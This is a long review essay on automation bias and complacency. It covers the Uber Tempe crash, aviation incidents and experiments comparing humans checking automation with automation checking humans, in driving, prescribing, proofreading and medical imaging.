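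Two years later, an Allegheny Airlines captain did the opposite and continued an approach that was too fast, although his ground proximity warning went off three times. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway 61 knots above its reference speed, landed about halfway along and overran the far end. Trusting warnings more would have helped this captain, but not the crew in Denver.

### The Tempe crash

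In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, which did all the driving on a mapped route. The operator behind the wheel was the system's backup and was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The woman was pushing a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 45 miles an hour.

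According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It repeatedly changed its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it disregarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she was crossing the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

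Uber had programmed the system to delay braking for one second at this point, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The operator could take over during that second, but the car did not alert her that it had begun. When the second ended, the system could not avoid the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact. The system sounded an alert and started to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

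The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 45 miles an hour to travel about a third of a mile. Someone steering could hardly have looked away for so long. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the crash and did not look up until about 1 second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

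Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She may have been relying on the car to alert her when she needed to act, although a single response is not much evidence.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause and described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It is hard to tell from one crash how much of her inattention the automation caused, since people also look at phones in ordinary cars. But she had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and the car could stay on the road without her attention. She used her phone even though Uber's rules made doing so while operating a vehicle grounds for dismissal. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two operators to one, and it rarely checked what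 operators did, though it had the means. The NTSB listed Uber's ineffective oversight and its lack of adequate measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

If the operator had been driving the Volvo herself, she would have had an automated backup. The car came with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, and both worked in manual mode. Uber's design switched them off whenever the automated driving system was on and the operator was its backup, because Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

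Volvo simulated what its factory system would have done, using 20 variations in the woman's walking speed and direction. With no response from the operator, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other 3. The warning would have come 2.5 seconds before impact and the braking 1.4 seconds before. If the operator had needed three seconds to respond, as she did earlier in the trip, the warning alone would have come too late. Volvo's system would have started braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's detected the emergency, so much of the difference in outcome probably came from Uber's decisions to delay the braking and limit its force.

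These results probably show the factory system at its best, because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the woman walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at speeds up to 43 miles an hour, about the car's speed when braking would have begun. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, then recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it. The NTSB concluded only that the factory system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe.

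When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo system could stay on. It also put a second operator back in the car and monitored operators' attention in real time. The operators were still the backup to the automated driver, but they now had automated backup too.

### What case reports leave out

Investigators study crashes and seldom hear about the times a test operator took over and no crash followed. The cases show how each arrangement can fail, but not how often it does or whether the other would fail more often.

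Large collections of incident reports have the same limitation. According to figures that US Airways presented to the Royal Aeronautical Society, NASA's reporting system recorded 104,880 incidents between 1983 and 1990, including 33,992 altitude deviations caused by flight crews. Calculating a failure rate would also require the total number of altitude changes that crews made. Pilots submit these reports voluntarily, partly because doing so gives them limited immunity from legal action, and missing an altitude can lead to a fine or a suspended licence. They may therefore report this error more readily than errors that carry no penalty. Palmer and colleagues say that such reports can establish little with certainty beyond a minimum number of incidents.

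The researchers compared 50 altitude deviations from older cockpits with 50 from newer, more automated ones. Pilots mentioned failing to monitor the autopilot in 6 of the older group and 10 of the newer. They had set the wrong altitude in the alerter in 5 of the newer group and none of the older. Automation seems to have changed the kinds of error that pilots made, but the sample can't show whether it made errors more common, because the researchers chose equal numbers from each group.

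Accounts of accidents can also change as people retell them. In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Norman (2016) corrected an article of the same name that he had written with Steve Casner and Ed Hutchins. The article had described the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 at an air show as a struggle in which the automation flew the aircraft into trees. John Lauber, a former member of the US National Transportation Safety Board who later worked for Airbus, pointed them to the accident report and said that the captain had deliberately flown so low and with so little energy that the aircraft could not clear the trees. Norman admitted that he and his co-authors had repeated rumours without rereading the report, but maintained that the error did not affect their argument.

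Counting accidents before and after a device comes into use can reveal benefits that are not visible in individual cases. The ground proximity warning system, whose warning the Allegheny captain ignored, became mandatory in the United States in 1974. Pilots often complained about its false alarms, but Wiener and Curry report that far fewer aircraft were flown into the ground after its introduction, both in the United States and worldwide. They judged the system very favourably on balance, although they thought it impossible to know how many aircraft it had saved. Other improvements in aviation may also explain part of the fall in accidents.

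## Experiments in which automation checks a person

Experiments can test whether people do their own part of a task less well when they know an automated checker is present. Researchers can give the same task to people with and without a checker, and can decide when the checker will fail. Accident reports cannot show how a crew would have done without its automation.

Whether an automated checker helps people depends on which errors the researchers count. People with a checker usually do worse on the errors it misses than people working alone. They can still do better overall, because the checker catches many errors that they would have missed.

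### Prompts in a simulated cockpit

The simulated flight task that Linda Skitka ran with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick shows both results. Half of the 80 students had a computer aid that announced events, and the other half had only their gauges and a map. Everyone flew eight trials of just over eight minutes each, with 100 events in total. According to Skitka, the aid gave a correct prompt for 88 events, no prompt for six and a wrong recommendation for six.

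Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it did not announce, while students without it missed only 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, although they knew that the gauges and the map were always right. On the other 88 events they did better than the students who had no aid. The table gives the average number of correct responses:

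| Events | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

(The "about 6" is what remains after subtracting the unaided students' other scores from their total.)

So students with the aid gave about six fewer correct responses than unaided students where it failed and about eleven more where it worked, a net gain of about five. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described "the disparity in performance with and without automated aids" as a cause for alarm about cockpit design. The unaided students did better only on the 12 events where the aid failed.

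The net gain of five comes from counting every event equally. If the events on which the aid failed had mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as the others, the students would have done better without it. The failures could easily matter that much in a real cockpit, where an aid may handle routine events well but fail on strange and dangerous ones.

Whether the aid helps overall also depends on how often it fails. At the rates in the table, with failures still split evenly between missing and wrong prompts, the students' total would fall below the unaided group's only if the aid failed on more than about one event in five. If it failed on one event in a hundred, the students would gain about 12 correct responses per hundred events. These estimates assume that people would keep catching the same share of the aid's failures, which is doubtful if a better aid leads them to check less.

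The aided students scored 88.67, barely more than the 88 or so they would have scored by always obeying the aid, which was right on 88 events. If they had followed every correct prompt and handled the other 12 events as well as the unaided students did, they would have scored almost 100. A second checker should help most when it and the person make errors on different events, as the aid and the unaided students mostly did, but the aided students lost nearly all of that advantage by relying on the aid.

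They did this even though they underestimated the aid, estimating on average that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. The students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and those who thought it failed more often made fewer. These correlations among 39 people are weak evidence about causes, but they are consistent with some students having handed over part of the job. They tracked the target with the joystick no better than the others, so any attention they saved did not go into that task. They also reported putting in as much effort.

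The design limits how far the result applies to automation as backup, because the aid announced events as they occurred and a student had little chance to notice one first. A backup such as emergency braking acts only after the person has failed to respond.

### Alerts that were right, wrong or absent

Prescribing software comes closer to a pure backup, because it checks a prescription after the doctor has entered it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, David Lyell and colleagues tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student was given a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe for each of nine simulated patients. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine possible prescribing errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

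For three patients, the software correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. For another three, it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and raised an alert about a safe one. For the remaining three it did no checking, and the students knew this. They could open a drug reference at any point, and the researchers told them to trust it over the alerts, which were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect". The results were as follows:

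| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Students withheld the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The students missed half of the dangerous prescriptions when they knew no software was checking, and more than three-quarters when they wrongly expected the software to catch them. The same students worked under all three conditions, so differences between groups cannot explain the gap.

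The software's silence may not account for all of that increase. Whenever the software missed the dangerous medicine, it also flagged a safe one. A student who had removed a medicine on the software's advice may have felt they had solved this patient's problem and checked the rest of the list less carefully. To isolate the effect of silence, the researchers would have needed a fourth condition in which the software missed the error and raised no false alarm.

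Overall, the software still reduced dangerous prescriptions. Although it failed for half of the patients, students using it prescribed the dangerous medicine for about 43 percent of all the patients it checked, compared with 49 percent without it. If it had worked for 95 percent of patients and the students had behaved in the same way, the figure would have been about 12 percent. On this measure, software that worked for only 42 percent of patients would have been slightly better than none.

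False alerts did more damage. When the software failed half the time, students withheld the safe medicine from about 35 percent of patients, compared with 7 percent when they worked alone. If withholding a safe medicine is counted as equal to prescribing a dangerous one, the software would have to work for about two-thirds of patients to be worth having. In practice it would probably have to do better, because every patient in the experiment had a dangerous medicine on the list, whereas most real prescriptions are safe and each safe one could set off a false alert.

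The students sometimes overrode correct alerts, often because the patient already took the medicine or needed it for the condition in question. Some who overrode false alerts explained that the drug reference listed no such interaction, so the check the researchers had recommended worked for those who made it. Lyell and colleagues also expected interruptions and longer medicine lists to make students depend on the software more, but found no effect of either. They suspect the longer lists were not hard enough to make a difference, since students missed about as many errors on the short ones.

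### When the total falls

People who are already good at a task have less to gain from a checker than medical students who miss half of the errors by themselves, and in a proofreading experiment a checker hurt their performance the most. Dennis Galletta, a professor of information systems, and his colleagues asked 33 undergraduates to correct a one-page business letter in Microsoft Word. About half had the spelling and grammar checker on, with its red and green underlining. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that students with higher verbal scores on the SAT, a US college admission test, made an average of 5 errors without the software and 16 with it. Students with lower scores averaged 12.3 errors without it and 17 with it.

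The total got worse here because of how the researchers built the letter. In the full experiment of 65 students, only a third of the planted items were errors that Word flagged correctly. Another third were errors it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and the rest were correct passages that it underlined. Both weaker and stronger writers did better with the software on the errors it flagged, and the weaker writers caught up with the stronger ones. On the errors it missed, the stronger writers left nearly twice as many uncorrected as they did without it. Both groups also introduced errors into correct passages by following its suggestions.

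Most errors in an ordinary letter are simple misspellings, which the software catches, so the totals are weak evidence on whether writers should turn it off. The comparison between the two groups is more informative. Skilled writers find most of the flagged errors anyway, so the software helps them little when it works and can still do harm when it fails. An organisation that gives a checker to its best writers should therefore expect a smaller net gain than a test on novices would suggest, and possibly a loss.

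*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) also studied professionals. CAD software marks areas of a mammogram that may contain a cancer, and the reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In an earlier British trial, 50 readers examined 180 cases both with and without the marks, and their average performance did not change significantly. But the software missed only about 16 cancers in that trial, too few to show how readers behave when it fails.

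Alberdi and colleagues chose 60 new cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial examined these cases with the software's marks. They recalled 52 percent of the cancers, which was so low that the researchers could not tell whether the software had misled the readers or the cases were unusually hard. The researchers then showed the same cases, without marks, to 19 other readers, who recalled 68 percent of the cancers.

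The gap was widest for cancers on films that the software had not marked at all. Readers recalled 21 percent of these with the software and 46 percent without it. For cancers on films where the software had marked only the wrong places, the figures were 53 and 66 percent. Six experienced readers later judged the difficulty of each case, and their answers suggested that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. With these six excluded, the gap for unmarked films was only slightly narrower, at 33 percent with the software and 54 percent without it.

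A comparison between two separate groups of readers is weaker evidence than Lyell's comparison within the same people. The researchers had not planned the second study when they ran the first, so they could not assign readers at random. The first group included 12 radiologists, while the second included 6 and had more breast clinicians. Readers with the software also recalled fewer of the cancers it had marked correctly, 81 percent against 90 percent for readers without it. That difference could be due to chance, but correct marks should, if anything, have helped. The first group may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If that reluctance caused the 9-point gap and reduced recall of unmarked cancers by the same amount, about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers could still be due to the software.

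The readers with the software did better on healthy women. When a normal film had no marks, they correctly decided against recall in 94 percent of cases, compared with 88 percent for the readers without the software. Alberdi and colleagues think that readers took an unmarked film as reassurance. The software often marked normal films, so the absence of marks carried some real information. A reader who had spotted a doubtful shadow might then decide that it was harmless because the software had not marked it. This is reliance, in the sense of relaxing when an alarm is silent, but it affects how readers judge the signs they find as well as how they search for them.

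### Warning the driver or taking control

Each of these checkers leaves the final action to the person, but a backup in a car can act without the driver. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) used a driving simulator to compare three systems for a driver who starts to change lanes when another car is in the blind spot. The first sounded a warning. The second made the steering wheel heavier, but the driver could still complete the lane change by pushing harder. The third cancelled the driver's steering. The second system corresponds to the soft protection on Boeing aircraft, and the third to the hard protection on Airbus aircraft. Hard protection prevented collisions more effectively than soft protection, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two systems.

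Earlier simulator experiments had compared warnings with automatic action. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai found in *Support by Warning or by Action* (2007) that drivers had fewer accidents with either kind of help than with none. In *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (2008), they found that warnings sometimes failed to keep the driver safe when time or information was short. When drivers could override the automatic action, a driver who misread the situation could undo some of its benefit.

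In a later study from the same university, *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems*, Muslim and Itoh assigned 40 drivers to four groups of ten, and each driver faced four hazardous lane changes. The group with no help collided in 27 of 40 cases. The group with a stiffened wheel collided in 10, and the group with automatic steering that disconnected the wheel had no collisions. The fourth group had an adaptive system that stiffened the wheel for most hazards and took over only for cars in the blind spot, and it collided in 5.

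In that experiment the systems could detect every hazard. In an earlier one, with 48 drivers, they could not detect two of the three kinds of hazard: a car coming up fast from behind, and the car ahead braking suddenly just after the driver or the system had abandoned a lane change. With these two hazards, automatic steering had no advantage over the stiffened wheel. Drivers collided in 43 of 96 cases with automatic steering and in 39 of 96 with the stiffened wheel. Muslim and Itoh blame drivers' overestimate of the systems' abilities, and the drivers did assume that the systems were completely reliable. But the experiment had no group without help, so the hazards may simply have been hard to avoid.

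The simulator's screens did not show the blind spot, so even a perfectly attentive driver could not have seen a car there. The experiments show that a backup can supply information the driver lacks, and that a backup that acts by itself works better than one that relies on the driver to respond. They provide much less evidence about whether drivers who have such a system stop checking their mirrors.

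Taking control also makes the system's own errors more serious. In *機械はヒューマンエラー事故を防止できる*, a Japanese essay on whether machines can prevent accidents caused by human error, Inagaki (稲垣, 2018) argues that hard protection is a good method only if the machine's judgment is guaranteed to be right. He describes a tanker full of petrol that brakes suddenly in front of a driver who has no room to stop. Swerving towards a car in the next lane might be the lesser evil, but hard protection would prevent it. A driver with a stiffened wheel could force the turn, but that same freedom led to some of the 10 collisions.

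### Short sessions and frequent failures

All of these checkers failed far more often than people would tolerate at work. Skitka's aid was wrong or silent on 12 events in 100, Lyell's software failed for half of the patients it checked, and the mammography software missed two-thirds of the cancers. Researchers need many failures to measure anything in an hour or two, but frequent failures make the total look worse than it would be with a good checker. They may also make people's performance on each failure look better, because people have more reason to stay alert. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which highly accurate automation left people less able to detect its failures.

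However, people do not always notice that a checker has become worse. Ten of Alberdi's readers answered a questionnaire after using the software on the cases. Four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, although it had missed about twice as large a share. Five found its marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting. The readers had learned what to expect from the software when it worked well, and a single session of failures did not correct their expectations.

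The sessions were also too short to show the effects of months of use. Skitka's eight trials lasted 67 minutes in total. Muslim and Itoh (2020), in *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers’ Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, followed 42 drivers through four simulator sessions over a month, which is unusually long for this research. Without the system, there were 77 collisions in 168 hazardous lane changes. Collisions fell to 26 in the first session with the system, then to 8 and finally to none, as the drivers received more training. These figures show no sign of growing carelessness. But the drivers met the same four kinds of hazard each time, and no comparison group practised without the system, so the drivers may have learned the hazards as well as the system. The experiment also did not test how they responded if the system failed after they had come to trust it.

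The low stakes are harder to correct for. Skitka's students took part for course credit and Lyell's for two movie vouchers, and no patient could come to harm. People may check more carefully when an error could kill someone. Alberdi's professional readers showed a similar pattern, but their test put no patients at risk either. None of the automated checkers used a language model. A language model that gives reasons for its objections could be easier to verify, or more persuasive when it is wrong, and experiments with underlined words and marks on a film cannot show which.

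### Telling people to check

Instructions should help if people do their part less well because they misunderstand it. Skitka tested several instructions in a second experiment, in which 144 students used the same kind of aid alone or in pairs. Some learned only that they could verify the aid's recommendations, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every recommendation.

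The explicit lesson about the two errors reduced the average number of wrong recommendations that students followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59. Neither telling them that they must verify nor reminding them on the screen made a reliable difference. None of the measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. Adding a second person did not help either, although both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring. The second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, much as a co-pilot has other duties.

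The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense, because a wrong recommendation gives the student something to check at a particular moment. When the aid misses an event, nothing prompts the student to look, so the student has to keep watching the gauges as if the aid were not there.

Lyell and colleagues likewise recommend that doctors try to find every prescribing error themselves and treat the software as an independent check. Alberdi's readers were already instructed to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the computer's marks. But they had both the films and the marks in front of them when they made their decision, and nobody recorded what they had concluded from the films alone.

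## Experiments that compare the two arrangements

Comparing the two arrangements requires a study that tests both on the same task and ideally changes only who acts and who checks. An experiment that gives some people an automated checker and leaves others to work alone cannot show how they would have performed as the machine's supervisors. It is hard to change only the roles, because someone who supervises a machine is usually less busy than someone who does the work, sees the machine's output at a different time, and may feel less responsible for the result.

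### Steering help that waits for an error

In a driving simulator, 32 people drove the same empty road five times, once without steering help and once with each of four kinds of help. A computer held the speed at 100 km/h, so they only had to steer, and to press a button whenever a red square appeared on the screen.

The help came from a motor that turned the steering wheel. The controller predicted where the car would be one second later if the driver held the wheel still. Continuous help applied a force that grew with the predicted distance from the lane centre and with the predicted error in the car's direction, so drivers felt it most of the time. A stronger version doubled the force. The other two kinds applied no force until the predicted distance from the centre reached half a metre. One stopped as soon as the car was back within that distance, while the other kept guiding the car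 until it was within 10 centimetres of the centre.

While everything worked, the milder continuous help kept the car an average of 16 centimetres from the centre, compared with 21 for the simpler band and 23 for no help. Large errors matter more for safety, and the average driver's worst deviation was about 60 centimetres with either kind of help and 77 without. Drivers still found the continuous help more satisfying, and some complained that the simpler band was annoying and hard to interpret.

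The researchers then switched off the help just before a right-hand bend. They had told the drivers that this could happen, but not when. The table gives the average driver's largest distance from the lane centre in that bend and in a matching bend earlier in the drive:

| Steering help | Earlier bend, help on | Later bend, help switched off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 m | 0.46 m |
| Band | 0.42 m | 0.46 m |
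| Band, with return to centre | 0.37 m | 0.48 m |
| Continuous | 0.34 m | 0.56 m |
| Strong continuous | 0.27 m | 0.68 m |

People steered best with the strong continuous help and worst after losing it. After losing the band help, they steered about as well as they had without any help. The milder continuous help fell in between, and its disadvantage in the later bend could be due to chance.

*Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) describes this aftereffect as complacency, but it may have come more from how the drivers had learned to move their arms than from inattention. People who move against a steady force learn to compensate for it, and they overshoot when the force disappears. In the simulator, the drivers who had resisted the continuous help most strongly strayed furthest towards the inside of the bend in the first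 three seconds after the switch-off. The effect also passed quickly. With the continuous help working, drivers responded to the red squares slightly faster than with the simpler band, which would be unexpected if they had stopped paying attention.

The switch-off was also a gentler test for the band, because a driver who stays within half a metre of the centre gets no help from the band and loses nothing when it fails. With the simpler band, drivers were outside that limit only 2.8 percent of the time, and most did not notice that the system had been switched off, whereas drivers usually noticed when the continuous help stopped. Drivers' independence from a backup is an advantage, but it also means that a broken backup can go undetected until they need it.

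The researchers suggested that driving without continuous help might be more dangerous than losing it. After losing the strong help, drivers came within 3.7 seconds of crossing the edge of the lane on average, whereas drivers with no help or band help had come within about 2.5 seconds earlier in the drive. But the earlier figures are the lowest over six and a half minutes of driving, while the 3.7 seconds is the lowest in a single bend. In that bend, drivers who had had no help came no closer than 5.2 seconds on average.

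Continuous help does not make the driver a supervisor either, because the drivers still had to steer. With the strong version, some drivers resisted the motor and others almost let go of the wheel. Letting go would have kept the car an average of 16 centimetres from the centre, closer than most drivers managed without help.

### Does more automation fail harder?

The results in the table fit the lumberjack hypothesis, which holds that side effects such as poor performance after a failure grow with the degree of automation. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Lu and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which covered 18 experiments and found statistical support for the hypothesis. Jamieson and Skraaning have published a challenge to it, so it is not settled.

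Even if it is correct, it only partly answers the question about roles. A backup that can take over the steering completely may be as highly automated as a system that steers all the time. The two differ in how often they act and in what the person does in the meantime. Lu and colleagues also mention an argument that supervised automation, in the middle of the scale, is the most hazardous. The two ideas are compatible, because a fully automated car might leave its passengers helpless when it fails and still be safer overall if it fails rarely enough.

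### A backup that watches the driver's eyes

Drivers are attentive most of the time, so a car could leave the steering to them and take over only when they look away. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, compared this "adaptive backup" with the reverse arrangement, in which the car steered itself and handed control back to any driver who stopped watching the road. Many cars with partial automation did something similar at the time, returning control to drivers who did not supervise them closely enough.

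Thirty-one people drove a simulator with each system and once with no automation, at a constant speed on an empty road. Six times per drive, they heard a beep and had to change a CD in a player beside the steering wheel, looking at the player while they did it. The backup took over the steering after the driver had looked away from the screen for 1.5 seconds and gave it back after the driver had looked at the road for 4.5 seconds. The mirror-image system used similar limits in reverse.

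| | No automation | Backup | Control handed to distracted driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Worst distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Self-rated workload (0–100%) | 47% | 32% | 47% |

(All figures are medians across drivers.)

The lane was 5 metres wide, so a deviation of 2.5 metres puts the middle of the car on the edge of the lane. The system that steered by default kept the car closest to the centre overall, because it steered three-quarters of the time. It also had the largest errors, so judging the two systems by their typical performance would favour the more dangerous one. The difference between its largest errors and those of unassisted driving could be due to chance.

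The handover itself probably made the worst errors larger, because the steering wheel was disconnected during automated driving. When the driver regained control, the car's steering jumped to whatever angle the wheel was at. A better handover might reduce the errors, but the driver would still be looking at a CD player when it began.

The backup did lead to mild overreliance. A few seconds after the beep, more drivers had their eyes off the road with the backup than with either of the other systems, and they scored slightly higher on the CD task. This did no harm in the experiment, because the backup never failed and there was nothing on the road to hit. On a real road, the extra time spent looking away would add risk whenever the backup missed a hazard. *Adaptive automation* also found that 22 of the 31 drivers preferred the backup and only one preferred the mirror image, though this may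 be partly because the backup let them ignore the road for as long as they liked. The paper discussed the opposite problem, distrust of a system that takes control by itself, but did not measure it.

### When the automation misses the obstacle

Cabrall and colleagues added the missing hazards two years later. They randomly assigned 91 students to supervise an automated car, drive with an adaptive backup, or drive without automation, and analysed results from 89. Each drive lasted under three minutes. A fallen tree blocked the road after about one minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two, and the automation would drive straight into both. At the automated car's speed, drivers had about five seconds to respond to the tree and two to respond to the motorcycle. Throughout the drive, everyone also had to repeat numbers shown on a laptop to one side.

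The backup had four versions. Two took over and slowed the car down whenever the driver looked away for too long. The other two took over only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something. One version of each kind showed on the dashboard when it was active. The other was invisible, and the students who had it believed they were driving an ordinary car.

| | Supervising | Driving with backup | Driving without automation |
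|---|---|---|---|
| Time visually distracted | 75% | 54% | 53% |
| Score on the number task | 74% | 36% | 44% |
| No attempt to avoid the obstacle | 16 of 52 | 3 of 102 | not comparable |
| Collisions | at least 16 of 52 | 45 of 102 | 0 of 24 |

The top two rows give the clearest evidence so far that the role itself affects attention. All the groups had the same road, the same distracting task and the same instruction to do both as well as they could. The supervisors put more of their effort into the numbers, as the theory predicts for people whose car keeps going when they stop watching. The drivers with a backup looked away about as much as those without one. Whether they could see that they had a backup made almost no difference, so the overreliance found in the earlier experiment did not reappear. However, the drivers in that experiment had practised with their backup, which let them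 change CDs without losing speed. These students had not practised, and in half of the backup groups looking away slowed the car.

The researchers measured the two figures in the third row differently, so the backup's even larger apparent advantage there is less certain. For the supervisors, they looked for steering or braking in the recordings. Drivers with a backup were often steering and braking anyway, so for them the researchers used an observer's notes on whether each driver had noticed the obstacle.

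However, drivers with a backup hit the obstacle in 44 percent of cases, while drivers with no automation never did. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 37 of the 45 collisions to features of the prototype. In 18 of these, the system malfunctioned, either leaving a distracted driver in control or keeping control from an attentive one. It seems fair to exclude those collisions when judging the idea of a backup.

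The other 19 are harder to dismiss because these drivers saw the obstacle and tried to avoid it, but could not get control back from the automation. Any backup that takes over must also give control back, sometimes within a second or two. The system was designed to return control once the driver had watched the road for 2 seconds. A programming mistake doubled this to 4 seconds, but drivers had only about 2 seconds to avoid the motorcycle. Emergency braking avoids much of this problem because it acts only briefly.

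The two kinds of backup also differed more than the published conclusion suggests. The versions that waited for a conflict on the road had 33 collisions in 50 possible encounters, against 12 in 52 for those that reacted to glances alone. They were in control for 17 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the others, and drivers who could see the backup's status were more satisfied with the versions that waited. Cabrall and colleagues nevertheless concluded, based on time spent off the road and the drivers' ratings, that also requiring a conflict reduced unnecessary takeovers without harming safety.

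Speed may explain part of that gap. The glance-only cars had travelled 1,937 metres on average by the end of the measured period, and at a steady 70 km/h the motorcycle would be about 2,300 metres along the route. Some of those drivers may never have reached it, and if so, the backup groups as a whole also had fewer than 102 encounters.

Half of the supervisors had to keep one hand on the wheel, and they failed to respond to 4 of 26 obstacles. The other half kept their hands off and failed to respond to 12 of 26, and 10 of these 13 supervisors made no attempt to avoid the tree. Yet the two groups looked away equally often. If holding the wheel helps people act on what they see, some of the advantage of driving over supervising may come from physical involvement rather than from watching the road. A reviewer who only reads a document has no obvious equivalent to holding the wheel.

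### Who looks at the image first

In medical imaging, researchers can change whether the human or the machine goes first without changing the human's job. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to examine 40 X-rays of dogs and decide which of 33 findings each one showed. An AI tool gave its confidence in every finding and put a red flag next to those at 60 percent or more. Eleven radiologists saw the X-ray and the AI's output together. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the AI's output and could change their answers.

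The first workflow puts the radiologist closer to being the AI's backup, while the second resembles automation as backup. Both groups used the same AI on the same images and made the final decision, so they differed in far fewer ways than the groups in the driving experiments.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed that it was present 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who had judged first. This could mean only that they made sensible use of the AI's information, so Fogliato and colleagues also looked at findings just above and just below the cut-off for a flag. The AI was almost equally unsure about both, and a radiologist who weighed its confidence sensibly would treat them almost alike:

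| AI's confidence | Saw the AI from the start | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59%, no flag | 20% marked present | 25% marked present |
| 60–65%, red flag | 48% marked present | 40% marked present |

The share rose by 28 percentage points across the cut-off for radiologists who saw the AI from the start, and by 15 for those who judged first. A small rise in confidence could hardly justify either jump, and the radiologists who judged first should have been less exposed to the flag. They rarely revised their judgments, so their smaller jump may come mostly from real differences between the findings. If so, the flag itself accounted for about 13 points of the rise among radiologists who saw the AI from the start.

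The flag had much less influence when the stakes were higher. For flagged findings that needed immediate care, the two groups agreed with the AI 67 and 65 percent of the time. For the other flagged findings, they agreed 76 and 65 percent of the time. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists put more effort into the critical findings. They made this comparison only after seeing the results, so it needs repeating, but it gives some reason to doubt that people are at their most careful in laboratory tasks with nothing at stake.

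Judging first protected the radiologists from the AI's errors and also from its help. On the findings where experts usually agree, so that the correct answer was most certain, the results were as follows:

| | Saw the AI from the start | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Seeing the AI from the start gains 2 points when the AI is right and loses 4 when it is wrong, so it is better overall if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. This AI was right about 94 percent of all findings. However, these differences are small and uncertain, and overall accuracy is a poor measure. Only 7 percent of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93 percent, more than either group. Radiologists who saw the AI from the start missed 16 percent of real findings, compared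 with 17 percent for those who judged first.

The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They revised about 5 percent of the answers that disagreed with the AI, so the AI, as backup, could do little to improve the results. They had some reason to resist, since only about half of the AI's flags were correct. But the AI outperformed them on most measures, and they would probably have done better by accepting more of its advice. People find it hard to reverse a decision they have made, and in this workflow the radiologists had to reopen an examination they had just finished.

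The display's design may have made that worse, because it showed the AI's output for all 33 findings, including those on which the AI agreed with the radiologist. A backup that showed only its disagreements, and perhaps only the confident ones, would take less effort to consult, but the experiment did not test one.

Recording a provisional diagnosis added no measurable time. Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image, although individuals varied so much that the study could have missed a modest difference. The radiologists who saw the AI from the start were more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it, and rated it more useful. They may have been taking the AI more seriously, which helps when it is right.

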